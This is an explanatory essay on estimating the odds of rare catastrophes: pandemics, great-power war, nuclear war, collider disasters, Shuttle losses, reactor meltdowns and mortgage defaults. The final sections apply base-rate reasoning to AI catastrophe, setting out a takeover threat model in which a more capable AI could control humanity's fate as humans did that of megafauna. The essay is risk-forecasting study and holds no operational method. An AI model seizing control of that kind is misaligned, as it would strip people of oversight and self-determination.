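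The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 was about 1.1% around 1918, or once in 91 years. Marani and colleagues used the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 to put it at 0.25%, or once in 400 years, which is about a 2.5% chance per decade. An epidemic as intense as Covid-19 should come about once in 59 years, a 16% chance per decade. If new diseases began to appear three times as often, as some research on environmental change suggests they might, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would come about once in 127 years.

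They give a range of 332 to 489 years around the 400-year estimate, which looks narrow for an event of this kind. The range comes from randomly changing each historical death toll by up to half, so it accounts for errors in the tolls but not for the possibility that modern medicine has changed the pattern itself. A response can also hide the size of a threat. Models suggest that Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people in some countries without lockdowns and other precautions. If the same was true overall, the unchecked epidemic would have been a once-in-209-years event.

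Samotsvety used a much simpler count. Four pandemics in the last hundred years killed more than a million people in a single year. That is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, chance of at least one in the next decade. The forecasters lowered this to 22%, partly because medicine has improved. Their hundred-year window began just after the 1918 influenza. Including it would add one event and a few years, which would barely change the rate, but it would change any estimate of how bad a pandemic can get.

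### Whether war has declined

Historians call the period since 1945 the Long Peace, because no two great powers have fought a war on the scale of the world wars in that time. If war has become less likely, a rate based on the past two centuries is too high. The psychologist Steven Pinker documented the decline in war in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, but several statisticians have since argued that it could be due to chance.

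Clauset tested whether the decline in large wars since 1940 could be luck, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A large war, one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterward. He then simulated histories in which the danger of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

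This result doesn't show that the danger stayed constant. The rate of large wars halved, but 95 wars are too few to tell whether the danger fell or the drop was luck. Clauset says the data can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

The same model gives a 43% chance per century, or about 5.5% per decade, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as World War II. This estimate rests on a single event. The simulations draw the size of each new war from the 95 on record, so each new war has a 1 in 95 chance of matching World War II. With about 52 new wars per century, the chance that at least one matches it is 1 − (94/95)⁵², or 42%.

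Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from a longer record. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so they consider sixty years without one far too short to prove that anything has changed. If such conflicts happen at random, the chance of going sixty years without one is 52%. The 93-year average is based on absolute deaths. When they measure each conflict by the share of humanity it killed, the average gap for an equally severe one falls to 35 years, because ancient wars then look much larger.

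Clauset objects to measuring deaths as a share of population, because populations have grown so fast that almost any steady number of deaths will look like a decline. He has a good point about studying what causes wars, since a larger population in Canada doesn't make a war in Yemen deadlier. But the share is the right measure for estimating the chance of losing a tenth of humanity, or all of it.

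In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker says that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. He also doubts that it was luck, because rich countries cut conscription and military spending as a share of their economies, stopped planning wars against one another, and almost stopped seizing territory over the same period. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has weakened the last point. Still, evidence of this kind can show a change in the risk of war long before the number of wars can.

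The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pinker's claim is about great powers and rich countries, while Clauset counts wars everywhere and suggests that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace in Europe. Pinker also accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive, the combination that matters most for extinction.

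Studies disagree on when the change happened. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that put a turning point around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. *Pi-Change* (2026) found breaks at 1913 and 1946, but the researchers had set their method to favor dates near the start of each world war. A more standard method found several other breaks as well. A cautious forecaster could use both rates for a war the size of World War II, taking 5.5% a decade if nothing has changed and a little under 3% if the danger has halved.

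### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Nobody can count human extinctions, but the length of time that humans have survived limits how likely extinction can have been. If the yearly chance is μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the rate is probably lower still. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* some 2 million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

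Estimates based on other species are similar. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the usual estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year.

This long record also shows that Steinhardt's pattern can't hold all the way to extinction. If frequency kept falling in proportion to severity up to 100%, extinction would have a 0.02% chance each year, or once in 5,000 years. Humans would have had less than a one in 100 quadrillion chance of lasting 200,000 years. Killing the last tenth of humanity must be much harder than the pattern implies, at least for the dangers our ancestors faced.

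The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. They don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, and modern conditions can worsen an old danger, as air travel does for disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the limits are still useful for these older dangers. Anyone who gives a natural disease a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must believe that modern life has made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

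A limit of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a decade. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is at least 870 times as high. The natural record doesn't contradict that estimate, because the estimate is about a new danger, but nearly all the support for it has to come from evidence about AI.

### Reading a record with no events

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Dividing zero events by 81 years gives a rate of zero, which would wrongly imply that nuclear war is impossible. Statisticians have several ways to get a more sensible estimate from n years with no events.

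The oldest is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every yearly probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the record. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is:

1 / (n + 2)

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed a starting point that puts more weight near 0% and 100%, which gives:

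0.5 / (n + 1)

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly risk without needing a prior estimate. If the risk is p each year, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n.

| Method | Calculation | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/83 | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/82 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
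| Rule of three | 3/81 | At most 3.7% | At most 31% |

The ten-year figures for Laplace and Jeffreys are slightly lower than a constant yearly risk would give, because each further safe year lowers the estimate for the next.

Laplace's estimate is about twice Jeffreys's, although both use the same 81 years, because they start from different priors, the probabilities someone assigns before looking at the record. Laplace's rule works as if we had seen two extra years, one with a nuclear war and one without. Jeffreys's works as if we had seen one extra year, counted as half a year with a nuclear war and half a year without. Someone who thinks deterrence is very reliable might start with a prior worth 1,000 years of evidence containing a single nuclear war. After 81 years without one, that person would estimate 1/1,081, or 0.09%, about a thirteenth of Laplace's estimate.

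With a short record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. ChatGPT became public four years ago, and AI hasn't caused a global catastrophe since. Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance of one in the coming year, and Jeffreys's gives 10%. Neither figure reflects much about AI, since the same formulas would give the same results for any new technology with that record, however harmless.

The starting date can matter as much as the formula. Samotsvety's forecasters considered the chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraphs around the world. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second. One storm in 165 years gives 2/167 a year, or 11.3% a decade. But the forecasters started the count in 1859 because of the storm. If the count starts just after it, the record has no events and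 the estimate falls to about 6%. Extrapolating from modern measurements of smaller storms gave 0.7%, with a range up to about 12%. Reconstructions of older storms gave 6.4%.

### What near misses add

Laplace's rule gives the same answer for 81 calm years without a disaster as for 81 years of constant crises without one. Near misses add information because they happen more often than disasters, so people can count them. The rate of disaster is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that each one becomes a disaster.

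The second number is usually a guess. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even." If he was right, spreading that chance over 81 years gives 0.4% to 0.6% a year from this crisis alone, about the same as Jeffreys's estimate, and every other crisis would add to that rate. But if the real chance was 5%, the crisis adds only 0.06% a year. Kennedy knew more about the crisis than almost anyone, but nobody can check his odds against a record of similar forecasts.

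Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's odds to compare new dangers, such as nuclear war, with natural ones. Even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, those odds imply that the chance of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined.

People also change their behavior after a near miss. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments to communicate faster in a crisis. The odds in 1962 may therefore overstate the danger of a similar crisis now, and averaging them over all 81 years mixes two levels of danger.

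### Nobody left to record an extinction

Every species that examines its own history finds that it has survived so far. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the rate of any kind of catastrophe that can destroy all observers. The "shadow" refers to the histories that nobody survives to see.

Suppose a supervolcano erupts in 10% of centuries and half of all eruptions kill everyone. Then 90% of centuries are quiet, 5% have an eruption that people survive, and 5% end in extinction. Survivors can only look back on the first two kinds, so they find eruptions in 5 out of 95 centuries, or 5.3%, which is about half the true rate. If every eruption killed everyone, survivors would find no past eruptions, whatever the true rate was.

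In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that, at any given level of danger, survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict, but he argues that their survival is also evidence that the danger is low. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, each with a 10% chance that an eruption has killed everyone by now, and 1,000 dangerous planets where the chance is 90%. About 900 of the safe planets and 100 of the dangerous ones still have people. None of these people see a fatal eruption in their planet's record, but 90% of the inhabited planets are safe, so someone who knows only that their planet has survived should think it is probably a safe one.

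Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each generation and q the chance that life survives one. The probability that n generations see k eruptions, none of them fatal, is proportional to:

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor, qᵏ, is the same whatever p is, so it doesn't affect which value of p is best supported. That value is k/n, the observed rate. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin to find out how often it lands heads, while a dog sometimes barks when it does. If the dog never barks, the share of tosses that land heads is still the best estimate.

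The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Defenders of the shadow take it as given that someone is here to look, which makes a record without extinction certain on any planet. Similarly, if a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, that is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish, whereas the survival of life depends directly on how often eruptions happen. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a related case by replacing extinction with a harmless event that permanently turns the sky from blue to green. Thomas's argument is stronger, since it uses the same rule of updating that people accept for coins and gives no special treatment to evidence they were certain to have.

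Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how much the shadow could matter if it were real, assuming that humans need time to develop science before anyone can examine the record. If that step can happen by chance at any time, their limits change by at most a factor of two. On a very dangerous planet, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would see only a short history behind them, so a long history is still evidence against high risk.

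The result is different if science always takes a fixed time. Max Tegmark and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that if observers need at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival can't rule out a universe in which most places like it lose all life every thousand years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible, because modern human behavior appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it became widespread elsewhere. Craters on the Moon also show how often large objects hit, without this kind of selection, because impacts there didn't affect whether humans survived.

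The anthropic shadow can hide only disasters that leave no observers, and most nuclear wars would leave some. If one nuclear war in a hundred would kill everyone, fully correcting for the shadow would raise Laplace's estimate only from 1.20% a year to about 1.22%.

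## When a very low risk estimate should be doubted

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war can't show that the yearly risk is one in a billion, because a risk a million times higher would probably have left the same record. An estimate that low has to come from an argument, such as a calculation of how a machine can fail, and the chance that the argument contains a mistake is often much larger than the estimated risk.

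### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the first half adds almost nothing. The total risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's one-in-a-billion figure.

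| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it.

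The mistake can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another used metric. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation have a 99% chance each, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the three is flawed.

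Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same distinction with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. People write faulty code, or swap two candidates' names, far more often than one time in a billion, so nobody should be that sure of the result. The less someone trusts the model, the closer to 50% their estimate should be, because they would have started at about 50% without it. This holds even if a faulty model is as likely to be too cautious as too confident.

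Alexander makes an exception for lotteries, where very low probabilities can be correct. If a lottery has a billion players, one in a billion is the right starting estimate of a given player's chance of winning, and anyone who rigged the draw is no more likely to have rigged it for that player than for anyone else. A very low estimate should be doubted when it depends on a single argument to get far below where a reasonable person would start. Someone who is 99% sure of such an argument can use it to lower their estimate by a factor of 100 at most.

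### Particle colliders

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, some people worried that it would destroy the Earth. In the scenario that physicists studied most closely, colliding gold nuclei create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter. The strangelet then turns the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it has converted the whole planet.

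Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are particles travelling through space at close to the speed of light, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon by now.

The comparison isn't exact, because a head-on collision between two beams can leave debris almost at rest. Debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon keeps moving fast, which makes it less likely to react with other matter. A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Stars would eventually absorb any strangelets from those collisions and explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen.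 The team concluded that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this limit was not low enough to be reassuring. With six billion people alive, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. A second team's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. That team had first described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. The CERN team wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at the highest risk its own limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

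These figures were upper limits, and Kent agrees that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But he argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to accept a risk that high. British rules for nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill a few people. He calculates that the same standard, applied to everyone on Earth, would require a yearly risk far below 1 in 10¹⁵. This calculation multiplies the probability by the world's population, which is how expected loss is calculated for any other hazard, though the leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd". A fairer objection, which Kent partly accepts, is that the comparison leaves out the benefits of the research.

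Ord and colleagues doubted the limit itself. The CERN team's argument for it had about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had left out the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right about the shadow, the omission was less serious than it looked.

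CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised fears that it would create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because several independent arguments are much less likely to all be wrong than a single argument is.

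"Probing the Improbable" concludes that the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider should not settle whether the collider is safe. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1 in 6.5 million. If the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%, and the paper finds no good argument for a figure that low.

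This last step is the weakest part of their case, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Kent lists five conditions that must all hold for a strangelet to destroy the Earth, starting with the existence of stable strange matter. Finding a mistake in the calculation about exploding stars would hardly make those conditions more likely. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but we would expect that even if the risk were one in a million.

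### The Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

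According to NASA's *Space Shuttle*, the fleet flew 135 missions and lost *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or one loss per 68 missions, on average. The chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right.

NASA had evidence against the low risk estimate before the Challenger accident. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and each Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters. NASA officials answered that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." According to Harry Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, an early risk study found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA chose to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.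 The Air Force complained that the study had set its risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction."

Managers also misread the warning signs. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, before a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger*. In a test, a seal had failed when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, so managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. A new bridge has no safety factor if its normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

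NASA later used what it had learned from 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at each stage of the Shuttle program. It put the first flight's chance of killing its crew at 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after accidents. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the Shuttle.

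This reconstruction is also a model. If every flight had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident. Either NASA was lucky or the reconstruction overstates the risk.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimate in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found at the time. If the true risk was still about 1 in 12, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 60. Unknown dangers therefore explain a factor of five, and most of the remaining gap came from managers ignoring the evidence they had.

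### Nuclear reactors

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the events that could start one, such as a broken pipe, and multiplying the chances that each safety system fails in turn. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of this kind, estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of operation that a US reactor's core would melt. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) gives a usual range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for core damage in an ordinary water-cooled reactor, with lower figures for the newest designs.

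Three accidents have badly damaged the cores of commercial power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The Primer Desk gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's total of 20,163 reactor-years up to the end of 2024. The rate is therefore about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 if Fukushima's three damaged reactors are counted separately. Including partial meltdowns at small early reactors would raise the rate further.

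| Calculated rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,163 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

Three accidents are too few to show that the Reactor Safety Study was wrong. They almost rule out 1 in 100,000 as an average for all reactors so far, but engineers calculate such figures for particular plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different from the ones in the American study. An industry response to the study's critics, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, said that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of four at most. The accident record so far is close to that limit.

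Sornette and colleagues got more evidence by including smaller accidents. Their list had 99 events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses had a heavy tail with an exponent of about 0.7, which means accidents above any given cost are about five times as common as those above ten times that cost. Accidents costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the standard calculations implied. After Chernobyl the number of accidents fell by roughly 70%, but the share that became very costly didn't change noticeably.

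They suggest that the calculations miss cascades, in which one failure causes the next. If an accident has a one-in-five chance of spreading at each stage, and each stage makes the damage ten times as large, then accidents at least ten times as damaging will be one-fifth as common. Analysts also usually studied one reactor at a time, although an earthquake or tsunami can hit several at once.

A shared cause can also make backup systems fail together. If two pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But if one in 100 of each pump's failures comes from a flood that disables both, the chance of losing both is about 11 in a million. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once.

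Other failures were missing from the calculations. Benjamin and colleagues blame the meltdown at Three Mile Island mainly on poor control-room instruments, which the Reactor Safety Study had not considered. Chernobyl's operators took dangerous actions of a kind that no analysis covered at the time. The people who report on reactor safety may also have reasons to be optimistic. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) cites a chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, who said that the industry was overconfident about risk and often underreported how severe accidents were.

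### Mortgage ratings and "25 standard deviation" days

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled claims on thousands of mortgages into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave many of them its top rating, AAA. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver reports that this rating implied a 0.12% chance of default within five years, but that about 28% of the AAA-rated CDOs defaulted.

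Silver explains the error with five mortgages that each have a 5% chance of default. The chance that all five default is one in 3.2 million if the defaults are independent, but one in 20 if a single cause makes either all of them default or none. The agencies modeled defaults as mostly independent, but when house prices fell across the United States, borrowers everywhere defaulted together. The agencies also had a reason not to check closely, since the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a rival.

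Some AAA ratings were more accurate. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that AAA securities backed directly by mortgages had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. The worst failures were among CDOs, which repackaged the riskier claims and relied most on the assumption that defaults were independent.

In August 2007, as some of Goldman Sachs's funds lost heavily, its chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures how far daily price changes typically fall from their average. If price changes followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of a loss that large on any given day would be about 3 in 10¹³⁸, far too small to expect one even in the about 5 trillion days since the universe began.

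Even for someone 99.9999% sure that price changes followed a bell curve, the one-in-a-million chance that they didn't would have mattered far more than the calculated risk. The losses showed that the model was wrong. Extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve predicts, and many funds had bought similar shares with borrowed money. When some had to sell, prices fell and forced others to sell too.

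### Low estimates that held

These three cases are famous because the estimates failed, so they are weak evidence of how often low estimates fail. Commercial aviation is the best example of a low estimate that did not understate the risk. The New York Times (2005) gave an industry estimate of one disaster in 2 million airline flights, or 50 in 100 million. US airlines made more than 100 million passenger flights from February 2009 until an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, and no crash in that period killed more than one person.

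Airlines make so many flights that small faults show up often, and investigators can have them fixed before they combine into a disaster. Feynman noted that aircraft engineers usually test materials and parts separately before building a whole engine, while NASA had designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, making its faults harder to find and fix. Regulators require that any failure that could destroy an airliner have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour. Nobody can test one such estimate directly, but if many of them were far too low, airliners would crash more often than they do. The method has still missed dangers. Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would quickly counteract a faulty automatic system, but two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

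Estimates of danger can also be too high. A NASA analysis gave the Apollo program less than a 5% chance of success, according to Jones. Six of the seven missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded, and every crew that left Earth came home. Jones credits the extraordinary care engineers took after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. But NASA's leaders feared that such estimates would frighten the public and stopped the analyses, so the Shuttle's designers never got a similar warning.

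An argument can also reach the right conclusion without supporting the number people attach to it. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated in the 1940s that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that the calculated risk had been slightly under three in a million. Kent found neither this figure in the analysis nor a way to derive it, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made it up.

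### How far to move the estimate

| Estimate | Stated risk | Observed rate | Observed / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 in 68 | 1,500 |
| AAA-rated CDOs | 0.12% in five years | 28% | 230 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Shuttle engineers | 1 in 100 flights | 1 in 68 | 1.5 |
| US airlines, 2009 to 2025 | 1 in 2 million flights | No disasters in over 100 million | Below 1 |

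No single correction fits all of these. For complex new machines, Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the risks an analysis misses are commonly four or five times as large as those it finds. The missed risks may only equal the known ones if the builders use familiar technology and aren't in a hurry, but may be nine times as large if the technology is new and the schedule extreme. The Delta rocket did well at first because its builders had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, add that analysts usually model a mature rocket, one whose faults early flights have already revealed. These rules can improve a careful analysis, but they can't make a number like the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 reliable.

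The flawed-argument formula doesn't supply a correction either, because someone still has to estimate P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If a skeptic argues that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance, an opponent can't get to 10% just by pointing out that the argument might be wrong. The opponent would need something like a 20% chance of a flaw and a 50% chance of catastrophe if there is one. Both numbers need evidence, and the skeptic and the opponent disagree mostly about the second.

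Ord and colleagues deny that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil just because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, they argue, and the two risks cancel out. In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, Yudkowsky describes telling a man who rejected evolution that the odds against humans and chimpanzees sharing so much DNA by coincidence were about 2 to the power of 750 million to one. The man replied, "But there's still a chance, right?" Yudkowsky admits that people who calculate such extreme odds are wrong far more often than the odds imply, but a possible error in his figure gave the man no reason to think that coincidence was likely.

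Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Suppose someone would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% without a particular argument, and at 10% if they were certain the argument was sound. If they are 70% sure it is sound, their estimate should be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1%, or 7.3%. Someone equally sure of the argument who would say 30% without it should estimate 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%.

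## Choosing past cases to compare with AI

The 1% and 30% in those last examples are estimates someone might make of the chance of AI catastrophe before accepting a particular argument about it. People often base such starting estimates on past cases, but nobody has yet lived alongside an AI that is generally more capable than humans, so the estimate depends on which past cases they consider similar enough to compare with AI.

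The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried several comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). For each one, he estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Past cases | What he counted | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable species arrives | Share of other species that died out | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions so far, which is none | 3.94% |
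| Product defects | Share of cars, drugs and meat with serious faults | 2.29% |
| AI incidents so far | Deaths linked to AI, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Calculated risks from asteroids, bioweapons and other dangers | 0.005% |

The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff calculated each mean from several figures, weighting each figure by how convincing he found it, and he calls the exercise rough.

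### Mammoths, apes and island birds

Freitas-Groff gives the species comparison the most weight in his overall averages, partly because people already use it to explain why they fear AI. He quotes Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans spread across the world between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. Half of all species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived.

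The 50% figure is based on humans alone. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never wiped out another species. The share falls to 6.25% when averaged over all eight, and to 0.11% when averaged over about 450 species of primate. He combined figures like these with others, such as the effect of mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters had no effect. His summary gives the result as 6.69%, but a more detailed part of the same document gives 8.24%.

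Whether the other apes belong in the count depends on how much more capable than people AI becomes. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The apes are a fair comparison if AI ends up only somewhat more capable than people, but only the human case is relevant if the gap is as wide as the one between humans and mammoths. Forecasters disagree about the size of that gap, and counting species can't settle that disagreement.

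Megafauna also died out at a higher rate than most animals. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, which is also the source of the 2% yearly rate of historical catastrophes, reports that 79% of mammal species weighing over 1,000 kg died out in this period, compared with 36% of those weighing 50 to 150 kg, roughly human size, and 10% of those weighing 10 to 50 kg. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can push deaths above births. A changing climate also contributed, especially in Eurasia.

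Animals that had never met humans did worst. According to Freitas-Groff, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Steinhardt explains that African and Eurasian mammals had time to develop defenses because they had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors for hundreds of thousands of years. This suggests that how quickly AI arrives matters as well as how capable it eventually becomes. People can improve their defenses much faster than mammals evolve, but only if they have some warning.

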